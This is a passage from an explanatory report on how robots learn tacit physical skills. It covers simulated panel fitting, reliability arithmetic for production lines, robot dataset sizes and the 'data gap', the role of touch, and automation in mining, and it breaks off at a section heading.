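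The whole experiment took place in a simulator. A robot arm with a suction gripper had to fit a half-metre square panel with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. A skilled operator recorded 50 demonstrations, then watched the robot practise for three hours and took over when it was about to jam. The robot had no force sensor, but it could detect contact because the arm then moved less than the policy commanded.

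In the easier version, the panel started on a rack. In the harder one, it started at a random position on the ground.

| Training method | Success from the rack | Success from the ground | Operator's time in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (an existing method) | 62% | 36% | None after the demonstrations |
| New method, practice without corrections | 87% | 76% | None after the demonstrations |
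| HIL-SERL | 92% | 82% | 20 and 26 minutes |
| New method, practice with corrections | 100% | 100% | 12 and 15 minutes |

Each success rate comes from 100 attempts without help. The new method differs from HIL-SERL mainly in choosing one second of movement at a time. This mattered a lot, because a version that chose one step at a time and got no corrections never succeeded.

In the harder version, the corrections helped the robot seat the panel. Without them, it got every panel it grasped into the opening but then seated only 81 per cent of them, whereas with the corrections it seated them all. About 15 minutes of an operator's help gave the robot most of the skill it had lacked, and the operator did not need to explain any of it.

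The trained policy was also faster than the operator, at about 19 seconds per window in the harder version. Jin and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it faster than a real installer, because the operator used a controller and the simulator gave the robot perfect measurements. They also ran only one official training session per method, all with the same operator, so another person's corrections might work less well. The system learned that operator's skill at steering a simulated arm, and an installer's feel for a real window, with its flexing frame and dusty opening, may involve much more.

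### Writing down the structure and tuning the rest

All these systems assume that an expert's movements contain the skill. In the Tactile Skills framework, which Johannsmeier, Schneider and colleagues (2025) present in *A process-centric manipulation taxonomy*, an expert instead writes down the structure of a job and the robot works out the numerical parameters.

For an Ethernet plug, the specification goes roughly like this:

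1. Start only if the gripper is holding the plug firmly enough.
2. Move the plug close to the socket.
3. Push until the force passes a threshold, which means the plug has touched something.
4. Search for the opening with small movements while pressing.
5. Stop when the plug is in the socket, or report an error if the grip weakens.

The framework sorts jobs by the forces they need, then by their conditions for success and failure. It uses this classification to choose a suitable control program with as few adjustable settings as possible. Either a learning algorithm or a human specialist then tunes the settings, such as speeds, pushing forces and the stiffness of the arm. Nobody has to specify in advance how hard the robot should push, but a person still has to specify that it pushes after touching, and someone moves the arm by hand to show it where the socket is.

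The researchers tried this on 28 skills, including inserting keys, cutting cloth and bending cables, and deliberately added errors to the target positions. With settings tuned for speed, every skill they tested succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time, and most never failed. Inserting the Ethernet plug took about a second. Settings tuned for gentle contact were less reliable for a few skills, and swiping a tablet succeeded only 66 per cent of the time. In a longer test, the robot assembled part of a bottling machine, an eight-step job with tolerances under a tenth of a millimetre. The job took 100 seconds, and the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts.

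This casts doubt on whether inserting a plug ever depended on knowledge that nobody could state. The specification is short, and the researchers suggest taking more specifications from German apprenticeship courses, which cover over 130 technical trades. The main thing missing from an apprentice's textbook is the numbers, which the robot finds by trial and error. The etching game ended with a similar division of labour, in which the engineer found the right region and the algorithm made the fine adjustments.

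The method works best where somebody understands the job well enough to break it into stages, and each new class of job needs a new design by hand. The framework also can't yet handle a part that slips or shifts in the gripper, which would rule out a lot of repair work. Learned policies have an advantage here, since a foam cover sits differently in the gripper each time and nobody has to anticipate every way it might bend. It is unclear how far this advantage extends, because the two approaches haven't been compared on the same set of industrial jobs.

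### Laboratory success and production lines

Luo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that future work should check for a success rate of "99.999%", to convince industry that the technology was ready. That is one failure in 100,000 attempts. SHIELD, at 99.8 per cent, fails once in 500 attempts, so it would have to fail about 200 times less often to reach that rate.

The success rate a robot needs depends on how serious a failure is. A line that fits one connector a minute for 16 hours makes 960 attempts a day. At 99.8 per cent, about two a day would fail and need someone's attention, which many plants could manage. At 77.5 per cent, the success rate from two hours of demonstrations with the foam covers, 216 would fail. Failures also accumulate across the stations on a line, as they do across the steps in a fab. If 20 stations each work 99.8 per cent of the time, only about 96 per cent of products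 get through without a fault.

Even a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could have a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The last column below gives this upper limit for each test.

| Experiment | Failures and attempts | Failures per 1,000 | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD, three connectors | 27 in 13,096 | 2 | 3 |
| SHIELD, moving socket | 0 in 1,637 | 0 | 2 |
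| Window fitting (simulated) | 0 in 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Tactile Skills, bottling part | 0 in 50 | 0 | 58 |
| FLUX-mimic, foam covers, eight hours of data | 2 in 40 | 50 | 149 |

To show 99.999 per cent with the same confidence, a robot would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. That would take less than four days of continuous work for a one-second plug and almost a year for the 100-second bottling part.

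Retrying can make up for some failures. If the foam-cover robot noticed each failure and got three independent tries, its success rate would rise from 77.5 per cent to about 99 per cent. But the tries wouldn't be independent if the same badly moulded part kept causing the failures. A failed attempt can also damage the part, and the extra time may hold up the station behind.

These results are good evidence that a robot can learn a single skill that nobody has put into words. The strongest evidence comes from the thousands of connector trials on real hardware. The window study suggests that a robot can learn to recover from a jam in the same way, though so far the only evidence for this is from simulation.

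The tests provide much less evidence about diagnosis, the work that made Orr's technicians valuable. In the car-part study, the researchers set up five or six variations of each job in advance and divided the attempts evenly among them, so the robots faced only situations the researchers had planned. No robot had to find out what was wrong with a machine. Freeing a jammed window comes closest, but the goal is always the same and a jam has only a few causes. When the Xerox copier showed the E053 code, the hard part was finding the cause, and the movements needed to change a dicorotron were presumably easy.

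A robot made espresso for thirteen hours, but none of these experiments covers weeks of unattended work, during which grippers wear, cameras get dirty and suppliers change the plastic. The experiments also include little testing at unfamiliar sites. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot worked in a new home, and the simulated window policy succeeded 87 to 100 per cent of the time on panels of other sizes. But BMW and mimic trained separate policies for their two kinds of robot, each at its own location, and didn't try either policy somewhere else.

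More demonstrations might be enough for common jobs. Chisari and colleagues call collecting data for each task the main cost of putting learned policies into factories. If each of the 40 jobs they first picked out needed eight hours of demonstrations, as the foam covers did to reach 95 per cent, the recording would take 320 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time. That is a small expense for a car plant, although the wiring result suggests that some jobs would need far more demonstrations. But if a fault occurs only once a year, an operator can record its repair only once a year, unless the company is willing to break a machine on purpose.

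## How much robot data exists and what recordings leave out

A car plant could record demonstrations of a few dozen jobs, but many robotics companies want a robot foundation model that needs only a little extra practice in each new plant. They expect training one to take far more recordings than anyone has. Roboticists usually measure the shortfall in hours. Some add that more hours won't help much if the recordings miss part of the skill, and they worry most about missing touch.

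### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of the shortfall in a Science Robotics editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). He compared the time a person would need to get through a language model's training data with the length of the largest robot dataset. He credits the idea to Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence.

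Goldberg gives the reading speed, 238 words a minute, in The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG* (2025). Someone who read at that speed day and night would get through about 125 million words a year:

238 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 ≈ 125 million

Reading for 100,000 years comes to about 12.5 trillion words. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026) uses a ratio of 1.3 tokens per word in *The Scale of Robot Training*, which makes this about 16 trillion tokens. That seems about right, since Potter (2026) says in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models train on tens of trillions.

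The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, so the gap is 100,000 to 1. He jokes that general-purpose robots will arrive in 100,000 years at the current rate of collection, but admits on the podcast that he is exaggerating to make a point.

The answer depends heavily on which language model one picks. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1,800 years of reading, and could already write fluent paragraphs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all accessible, good-quality text came to about 300 trillion tokens, or 1.8 million years. Goldberg's figure is therefore a rough indication of scale, and nobody has shown that a robot needs that much data.

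### Dataset sizes in 2026

In September 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, had only 3,500 hours of demonstrations. That is less than five months of non-stop recording.

Companies and research groups have more, usually because they combine open datasets with their own recordings. The training data for *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) includes 6,000 private hours and 4,000 public ones. *Being-H0.5* (2026) used 14,000 hours from 30 kinds of robot, some of them simulated, and *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) used 20,536 hours from 16 kinds of real robot. Adding these totals together would count some recordings more than once, because the groups draw on some of the same public datasets.

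Recordings of people total more hours than recordings of robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) released 50,000 hours of egocentric video, filmed with cameras that people wear while they work. It also mentions a private system, Dyna-2, whose developers used a million hours. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of robot hands, cites press reports of companies with between 270,000 and more than 500,000 hours of recordings from gloves and other wearable devices.

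| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years of non-stop recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K (open) | Robots | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| *ZERITH V2.5* | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| *Being-H0.5* | Robots, some simulated | 14,000 | 1.6 |
| *GigaBrain-0.7* | Robots | 20,536 | 2.3 |
| Ambi Robotics (private) | Robots sorting packages | about 193,000 | 22 |
| Ma and colleagues (open) | People, on video | 50,000 | 6 |
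| Private wearable sets (press reports) | People wearing devices | 270,000 to over 500,000 | 31 to over 57 |
| Dyna-2 (private) | People, on video | 1,000,000 | 114 |

Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected its 22 years of data in about four years, from machines that had sorted over 100 million packages for customers, or roughly seven seconds per package. The dataset is many times larger than the other robot datasets, but nearly all of it shows a suction cup picking up parcels. *GreenWAM* (2026), by contrast, draws on 1,217 small datasets that totaled 1,675 hours after filtering, an average of less than an hour and a half each.

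### How long a fleet of robots would take

A fleet of 10,000 robots would record 100,000 years of data in 10 years if every robot worked day and night. With one eight-hour shift a day, collecting the same amount would take 30 years, or 60 years if only half of the recordings were usable.

The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) quotes Goldberg's complaint that a person teleoperating a robot for eight hours produces only eight hours of data. Teleoperating 10,000 robots around the clock would take about 42,000 operators, each working 40 hours a week.

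A roboticist's blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, estimates that running 1,000 robots for a year would cost around $1 billion. At that price, 100,000 robot-years would cost $100 billion, though later years should be cheaper because a company would already own the robots.

The post itself is much more optimistic. It aims for two trillion useful tokens, the amount of text used to train Meta's Llama 2, and counts one useful token per camera frame at ten frames a second. That takes about 6,300 years of perfect recording, which the post raises to 70,000 robot-years to allow for downtime and useless data. It then assumes that each year of robot data can be stretched tenfold with simulation and tenfold again with human video:

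70,000 / (1,000 robots × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years

Without the two factors of ten, the same fleet would need 70 years. The roboticist concedes that the factors might not multiply. If a robot can learn what objects look like from both simulation and human video, but can't learn from either what happens when its gripper touches them, having both won't help much with contact.

### Why hours of reading and movement aren't equivalent

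Goldberg's comparison treats an hour of reading and an hour of movement as the same amount of training material. Measured in hours, a 16-trillion-token text corpus is more than 60,000 times as large as the robot recordings behind *Being-H0.5*. Measured in tokens, it is about 350 times as large, since the recordings contain 45.7 billion visual tokens.

Most of those visual tokens carry little information, however, because one frame of a robot arm over a table looks much like the next, whereas nearly every word of text adds something. At the blog post's rate of one useful token per frame, an hour of robot data contains 36,000 useful tokens, about twice as many tokens as a person reads in an hour.

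Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models. He points out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from about 20,000 common words. A robot moves in many directions at once, and the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints.

Robots may also be able to manage with less data. Many robot models, including the one BMW and mimic tested, start from a network already trained on text, pictures or video, so they don't need demonstrations to recognize a cable. A factory also may not need a general-purpose robot, and one that clips cables into door panels doesn't need training on unrelated tasks such as folding towels.

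People need far less than 100,000 years of experience. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience by age 20, equivalent to 13 years of continuous recording. A four-year apprenticeship adds perhaps 8,000 hours. This shows that an efficient enough learner doesn't need an internet's worth of data, but it doesn't show how to build such a learner.

Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. To get there sooner, he proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become useful at a narrow job and collect data while customers pay for them. Ambi and the robotaxi company Waymo both do this. Ordinary industrial robots already work around the clock, but Goldberg says their owners save little of the data, partly because a welding robot repeats the same movements all day.

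### Teleoperation, gloves, video and simulation

A company that wants more data can pay for better recordings or collect cheaper ones in bulk. The costs below are relative because companies rarely publish what they pay.

| Source | Cost of an hour | What it records | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: a robot and an operator | Camera images and the robot's exact movements | Touch, and the speed and skill of a bare hand |
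| Gloves and exoskeletons | Medium: a person and a device | Finger and wrist movements, and touch if the device has sensors for it | How a robot hand of another shape should move |
| Egocentric video | Low: a person and a camera | What the person saw, and roughly where their hands were | Force, hidden fingers and exact movements |
| Simulation | Low, once engineers have built it | Every position and force in the simulated world | How real materials rub, bend and stick |

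Teleoperation records movements that the robot can make, because the robot made them during the recording. But Potter explains that the controls are clumsy and that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so this method may not record dexterous work well.

People wearing a glove or exoskeleton use their own hands while the device records how their joints move. Some devices restrict the wearer to movements that a particular robot hand can copy. Using the recordings for a different robot hand requires converting the movements, which introduces errors.

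Egocentric video is cheap enough that a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free if its cleaners could wear cameras in their baseball caps. Turning such footage into training data loses a lot, though. Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours and kept 50,000, discarding footage in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped about or little happened. They then reduced each hand to eight numbers: three for the wrist's position, four for its rotation and one for the distance between the thumb and index finger. This format suits a robot with a two-finger gripper, but it leaves out what the other three fingers did.

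Simulation works very well for walking, and Goldberg says it also works fairly well for picking up rigid objects. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different settings, and a real robot running the resulting policy could put an apple on a plate. They didn't attempt insertion or soft materials, because simulators don't yet model those accurately enough. Two of the experts Understanding AI interviewed thought enough variety in simulation would overcome this problem, but most disagreed.

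Goldberg also gives an example of how hard it is to know what a dataset lacks. His laboratory trained a robot on millions of simulated grasps, then tested it on a bin of toys, car keys and the contents of people's garages. When the technology reached warehouses, a large share of the parcels were bags, which nobody had thought to try. Bags are hard to pick up because a suction cup that lands on a fold loses its grip when the fold opens. Any warehouse worker could have told the researchers about the bags, so this is another case of Collins's mismatched saliences.

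### Whether recordings of people help robots

Several research groups have found that policies improve steadily as they add recordings of people, but that each improvement costs more than the last. The relationship is roughly "log-linear":

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(hours)

If going from 100 hours to 1,000 adds 5 percentage points, then adding another 5 takes a total of 10,000 hours, and 5 more takes 100,000. At that rate, a dataset with 50,000 hours of video would have to grow to 500,000 hours to gain another 5 points.

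Ma and colleagues tested this with 100 to 50,000 hours of video. They then trained every policy on the same robot demonstrations and tested it on simulated tasks in unfamiliar scenes. Success rose roughly log-linearly with the amount of video, and faster when they added new tasks and places rather than more hours of the same ones. EgoScale, an earlier study, also found a log-linear pattern, but in the error in predicting movements.

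The results on real robots are encouraging but modest. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data, average success on 20 tasks the robot hadn't specifically trained for rose from 20 to 30.5 per cent. The benefit was much larger in another test, in which the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting after the robot had practised four tasks. A policy trained without the human video succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, and one trained with it succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time. Video seems to be particularly good at teaching a robot to ignore irrelevant details.

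Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Zeva-Ego*, compared the benefits of egocentric video and robot demonstrations. They began with a robot model that succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time on a set of simulated tasks. Adding 10,000 hours of egocentric video raised this to 75.3 per cent, and adding 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations instead raised it to 74.7. An hour of robot data therefore improved the model about as much as four or five hours of video, at least in that simulator and for a model that could already control a robot.

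Ordinary web video can be much less useful per hour than glove recordings. Pei reports that a system called Liber-0 performed better when first trained on 10,000 hours of glove recordings than on two million hours of web video, with identical training afterwards. On average, then, each hour of glove data helped more than 200 hours of web video did. The more closely a robot resembled a person, the more it gained from the same human data.

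YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, equal in length to a third of Goldberg's gap. At a ratio of 200 to 1, it would be worth less than 175 years of glove data, even if every video showed someone working by hand. This calculation is only an illustration, because two datasets of different sizes don't establish a fixed ratio.

*EgoHandWAM* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from training robots on recorded human hand movements. The researchers trained policies for two simulated jobs, gripping a pair of bottles and passing a block from one robot arm to the other. Some policies learned only from robot data, while others also learned from videos of people and recordings of their hand movements. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the hand movements so that they were paired with the wrong videos. If the hand movements taught the robot anything useful, this group should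 have done worse than the one with correctly paired recordings.

Adding matching hand movements to the robot data did not raise average success. With the bottles, the average was 16 per cent for robot data alone, 15 per cent with the matching hand movements and 15 per cent with the shuffled ones. With the block, the averages were 39, 38 and 42 per cent. Each average covers three training runs of 100 attempts each, and the runs varied a lot, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

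The result is compatible with the larger studies because Wang and colleagues used the human data differently. Their policies learned from the human recordings to predict what the camera would see next, but not to imitate the movements as actions. The team also used under 1,000 hours of recordings of people at tables. Still, the study shows that adding human video doesn't automatically make a robot better. Groups whose experiments show no benefit may be less likely to publish them.

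### How little of the data shows industrial work

Most recordings show people and robots in homes, laboratories and warehouses. EgoDex, one of the main open datasets, has 829 hours of people doing tabletop tasks such as folding laundry and tying shoelaces. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, say that the scarcity of good data keeps most research in simplified laboratory settings.

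The main exception is Egocentric-10K, an open dataset of 10,000 hours of video from cameras worn by factory workers. The workers' hand positions weren't measured, so researchers have to estimate hand movements from the video. Gen-HumanEgo, with about 1,800 hours, includes some industrial and agricultural work among its 10,000 tasks. BMW and mimic recorded 296 hours of work with car parts. The descriptions of these datasets don't mention mining, the servicing of chipmaking machines or the diagnosis of broken equipment. Some repairs probably appear in the factory footage, but nobody has published a count.

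This seems to be partly because nobody has asked. If 100 repair technicians each wore a camera for 1,800 hours a year, they would record 180,000 hours of footage annually, more than three times as much as the open set that Ma and colleagues released. About half might remain after the same filtering. The technicians would be doing their normal jobs, so the extra cost would be small. But their employers and customers would have to agree, and a chipmaker that guards its process recipes is unlikely to welcome cameras.

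Footage also wouldn't show the reasons for the technicians' decisions, and the captions in these datasets mostly don't give them either. For the internet videos that make up about four-fifths of Ma and colleagues' data, a language model wrote the captions from what was visible on screen. A company could ask its technicians to talk while they work, though the copier technicians Orr studied might have been more willing to talk over breakfast.

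### What touch adds

The skin on the palm side of a hand contains roughly 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure, vibration and stretching. One thing people use them for is deciding how hard to grip. To hold an object of weight *W* between two fingers, each finger must press with a force *N* of at least:

*N* = *W* / 2*μ*

Here *μ* is the coefficient of friction between skin and object. A 250-gram object weighs about 2.5 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.5 newtons, and if a film of oil halves the friction, each must press with at least 5. A camera may not detect the oil, but a person feels the object begin to slip and tightens their grip within about a tenth of a second, usually without noticing.

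In 2003, Anne-Sophie Augurelle and colleagues showed how much touch matters by having ten people move a 250-gram object up and down for 30 seconds, with and without their thumb and index finger anaesthetised. Nobody dropped it with normal sensation, but they dropped it in 36 per cent of trials when their fingers were numb. With numb fingers, they pressed harder than usual at first, but then their grip weakened and they didn't correct it.

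The Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson filmed a volunteer taking a match from a box and lighting it. With numb fingertips, she fumbled and took about four times as long, but she still lit the match.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used Johansson's films in a 2025 essay called *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. His argument is roughly this:

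1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. Companies that train humanoid robots mostly collect video of people's movements, which contains no touch.
3. Machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare that data. There is no comparable tradition for touch.
4. So collecting more video won't make these robots dexterous.

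The second step is mostly true, but companies could change the choice it describes. Some gloves now record touch, and Pei describes a research hand with 283 touch sensors and parts that cost less than $3,000. That sensor count is small compared with 17,000. There is also little evidence so far that what a robot learns with one kind of touch sensor carries over to another. A large touch dataset could therefore be hard to reuse, unlike video, which looks much the same whichever camera recorded it.

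The first step is where most of the disagreement lies. Dexterity may depend on touch in people without depending on it in every machine.

### Robots with and without touch

Robot experiments suggest that touch helps with some tasks and is unnecessary for others. In 2017, Roberto Calandra and colleagues recorded more than 9,000 attempts to pick things up by a robot whose gripper had touch-sensitive fingers. A network given both camera images and touch readings was better at predicting whether the object would stay in the gripper than one given only images.

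ForceVLA, a system that Jiawen Yu and colleagues described in 2025, adds a force sensor to a large robot model. Across five tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting a plug, its average success rate was about 23 percentage points higher than that of a similar model without force readings. It also has a new network component to handle the readings, which may explain part of the improvement. But the result fits the York chemistry measurements, in which a force sensor picked up a change that a camera barely showed.

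In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to any requested position. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but the researchers did not use them because they were hard to simulate. Cameras and fingertip positions were enough. Physical Intelligence's robots have since completed most of a set of household challenges, including making a peanut-butter sandwich, with cameras and simple grippers. The roboticist who set the challenges had thought the systems of the time could not do them.

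Robots can sometimes detect contact from the movement of their own arms, as the simulated window fitter did. This works for a large panel and a firm push, but probably not for a connector pin that is starting to bend.

### People who work without touch

People with permanently numb hands learn to handle things by watching them closely. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work on building sites using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that open when the wearer pulls a cable with their shoulder. They can't feel what the hook touches. If a person can weld with a hook, a robot doesn't need a human-like hand to weld.

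Goldberg similarly points out that surgeons could remove an appendix or sew up a wound with simple robotic grippers, even though for many years these tools gave them no sense of touch. They judged the force by watching how the tissue deformed. Goldberg broadly shares Brooks's doubts about humanoids, but he thinks judging force by sight is the most promising route to dexterity because good cameras are cheap.

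These examples show that a body without touch can do skilled work, but they are weaker evidence that a policy could *learn* the work from recordings without touch. The surgeons had spent years handling tissue with their own hands, so when they saw a stretched membrane they knew how it would feel. Most hook users once had hands, and they still feel some of the force through the cable and harness. People who have never had arms learn to do many things with their feet, which have a sense of touch. Goldberg accepts that interpreting the video is extremely difficult.

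The examples also don't show how much slower the work becomes. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that robot hands with 17 to 21 independently moving joints were 15 to 38 per cent better at gripping things stably than hands with 6 to 15. Xiaomi has a commercial interest in that finding because it makes a hand with 21 such joints, but the finding is at least based on factory work.

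For many factory jobs, an engineer can replace the hand's 17,000 receptors with one sensor in the right place. An automatic screwdriving station, for instance, detects a crossed thread from a change in torque. The engineer has to know in advance to check for crossed threads, which is reasonable for a station that drives the same screw all day. A fitter reaching behind a panel to find out why a pump is vibrating doesn't yet know whether to feel for heat, looseness or a leak.

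## Machines at work in mines

Mining companies used driverless trucks commercially long before anyone tried to train a robot foundation model. An open-pit mine drills holes in the rock, fills them with explosive, blasts, digs up the broken rock and hauls it to a crusher. A plant then grinds the ore and separates out the valuable mineral. Machines now do some of these jobs with nobody on board, while other jobs have hardly changed. Tacit knowledge explains only part of this difference.

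### Drilling, charging and blasting

Experienced drillers adjust a blast-hole drill by the sound and shaking of the rig. Instruments on the rig measure torque, the pressure on the bit and how fast the bit advances, so a controller can respond to changes in the rock without relying on a driller's hearing. At the most automated surface mines, one person in an office looks after several rigs.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Australian coal industry's research programme, describes a workstation that controls three rigs and cites a mine that reported drilling 37 per cent faster after automating. Some of the benefit comes from not stopping for breaks. At Los Bronces, a copper mine in Chile, a driller's one-hour lunch used to idle the rig for about two hours because the canteen was half an hour away.

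Loading the explosive is harder to automate. In a surface mine, a truck usually pumps it into the holes, but people on foot place the detonators, check the depth and top up each hole with crushed rock. Underground, the crew has to work close to a freshly blasted face, where rock may fall on them. Orica, which makes explosives, and Epiroc, which makes mining equipment, have developed a mostly remote-controlled machine called Avatel for this job. An operator in a protected cab steers a boom that places the charges, and because the detonators are wireless, nobody has to connect wires at the face. ABB and the Swedish mining company Boliden have gone further in trials, with a robot that finds and charges the holes itself.

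Blast holes often differ from the plan. Some cave in or fill with water, and a worker pushing in a hose by hand can feel that it has stopped short. A robot could measure the same resistance, but it would still need a way to clear the hole or a rule for giving up on it. Mistakes are dangerous because an unexploded charge may end up in the rock that an excavator digs next. Regulations generally make a licensed person responsible for the explosives, so someone would stay involved even if the robot never missed a hole.

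Firing the blast takes only a signal from a safe distance, but people still clear the area beforehand, guard the roads and return afterwards to look for charges that didn't explode.

### Digging

An excavator operator can't see the teeth of the bucket once they are in the ground. Operators judge what they have hit from how the machine slows, strains and changes pitch, and they ease the bucket up before it stalls. Most of the big excavators and shovels that load trucks still have an operator.

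Repeating a fixed digging movement doesn't work well for an excavator, because the ground varies. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) explains that when the soil is harder than expected, the bucket strays from its planned path and comes up partly empty. Limiting the force prevents a stall but can also leave the bucket partly empty.

In uniform soil, machines have been about as fast as people for decades. NREC's *Autonomous Loading System*, a page from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre, describes a robotic excavator from the 1990s that loaded trucks at roughly an expert's speed but could handle only one model of truck and one kind of soil. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2020), in *AES*, described a more capable excavator that could also remove rocks and avoid puddles, from the Chinese company Baidu.

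More recent experiments have mostly used harder ground. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) tested a learned policy on rocks in hard and soft soil. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to dig out buried objects, then ran it on a real 12-ton excavator. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) tested repeated digging from a changing pile on a much smaller scale.

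| Test | Machine | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, loading uniform soil | 25.0 seconds a load, bucket 105% full | 23.6 seconds a load, bucket 86% full |
| *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation*, scooping up rocks | 70% success | 83% success |
| Kadokawa and colleagues, removing buried steel objects | About 230 seconds | About 100 seconds |
| *From Target Selection to Digging*, five scoops in a row | 6.32 kg a scoop, 39 to 47 seconds each | 6.95 kg a scoop, 32 seconds each |

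Baidu's machine was slower per load but carried more:

bucketfuls per hour = (3,600 / seconds per load) × share of the bucket filled

This gives about 151 for the machine and 131 for the operator. The machine moved about 15 per cent more, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as closely equivalent. The comparison took place on a closed test field, in soil with no rocks or other obstacles. *An autonomous excavator system for material loading tasks* (2021), the journal version, adds that the system could run for 24 hours without help in an indoor test at a waste recycling plant.

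With small rocks in soft soil, the learned policy and the operator both succeeded 90 per cent of the time. In hard soil, the policy succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the operator 80 per cent. The operator had only about 300 hours of experience, so a veteran might have done better. The policy had particular trouble when debris built up around a rock, whereas the operator noticed the change and approached the rock from a better angle.

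Kadokawa and colleagues' policy removed the steel objects in over 90 per cent of real trials, but it couldn't detect an object falling out of the bucket during a dig. It therefore had to move slowly and carefully, and each dig took about 40 seconds. The licensed operator made more digs, but they were much shorter. In the small-scale test, the machine moved about 30 per cent less material per second than the professional, though it ran only three times and its times include starting up and finishing.

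These comparisons are rough. *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) notes that digging speed depends on the excavator's size, the soil and how the operator unloads. None of the tests used a large mining excavator, which can weigh hundreds of tons.

Two studies raise some doubt about how much operators depend on feel. In the boulder study, the researchers say their operator worked by sight alone, judging resistance from how the soil deformed and how the bucket moved. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe trials in which people drove a bulldozer by remote control with different combinations of pictures, sound and motion. Picture quality mattered most, and adding motion brought no benefit. Pushing loose material with a bulldozer is simpler than digging, but the result is similar to the one for surgeons, who learned to judge force by watching tissue.

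A machine can also get information about the ground from its own sensors. *Digging for Data* (2026) describes a way to estimate the size of the rocks in a pile from the forces and movements recorded during digging. The estimates seemed to depend somewhat on which of the two operators was digging, since one dug much more aggressively than the other. The researchers think the method would suit autonomous excavators better because they dig more consistently. Sensors may therefore be able to measure what an operator senses about the ground but finds hard to put into words.

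### How driverless trucks find their way

Once the rock is in the truck, the job becomes much more predictable. The systems differ between makers, but a trip goes roughly like this:

1. Staff draw the roads, loading areas and dumping areas on a digital map, and update it as the pit changes.
2. Dispatch software sends the truck to an excavator and then to a crusher or waste dump.
3. The truck finds its position by satellite and steers along its lane. The system reserves the stretch of road ahead, which drivers of other vehicles can see on a screen.
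4. The truck brakes if its sensors detect an obstacle, if another vehicle enters the reserved stretch or if it loses contact with the control system.

The trucks at the Yimin coal mine in northern China have no cabs. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reports that the trucks can update their shared map within minutes, and that the dispatch system lets them keep working while people repair part of the road. The mine needed a private 5G network to connect 100 trucks across almost 200 kilometres.

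A mine's owner decides who may use its roads, fits every vehicle with a transmitter and trains every driver. This is an example of what Autor calls environmental control. Children and cyclists rarely enter an iron ore pit. Komatsu, a large maker of mining trucks, is now working with the software company TIER IV on quarry and construction trucks that would do more than follow fixed routes. The companies haven't published any test results, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems*.

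People driving other vehicles cause many of the remaining problems. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks that the Western Australian regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In the most common type, with 18 incidents, a vehicle with a driver got in the way of a driverless truck. Seven of these ended in a collision. In one case, a driverless truck turned into the path of a water cart. The turning loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the water cart's driver.

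Wet roads caused ten more incidents. In one, a truck was going down a 7-degree ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels began to slide. On a slope, the distance a truck needs to stop is roughly:

distance = *v*² / (2*g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*))

Here *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *θ* is the angle of the slope and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. If *μ* is 0.4, a truck on that ramp stops in about 32 metres. If water halves *μ* to 0.2, the truck needs about 113 metres.

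An experienced driver would see the wet road and slow down before the ramp. The controller in the office can't see the road and relies on people in the pit to report its condition. Anyone who had driven there could easily put this know-how into words ("slow down, they've just watered the ramp"), but getting it to the controller in time is difficult.

### What driverless trucks have changed

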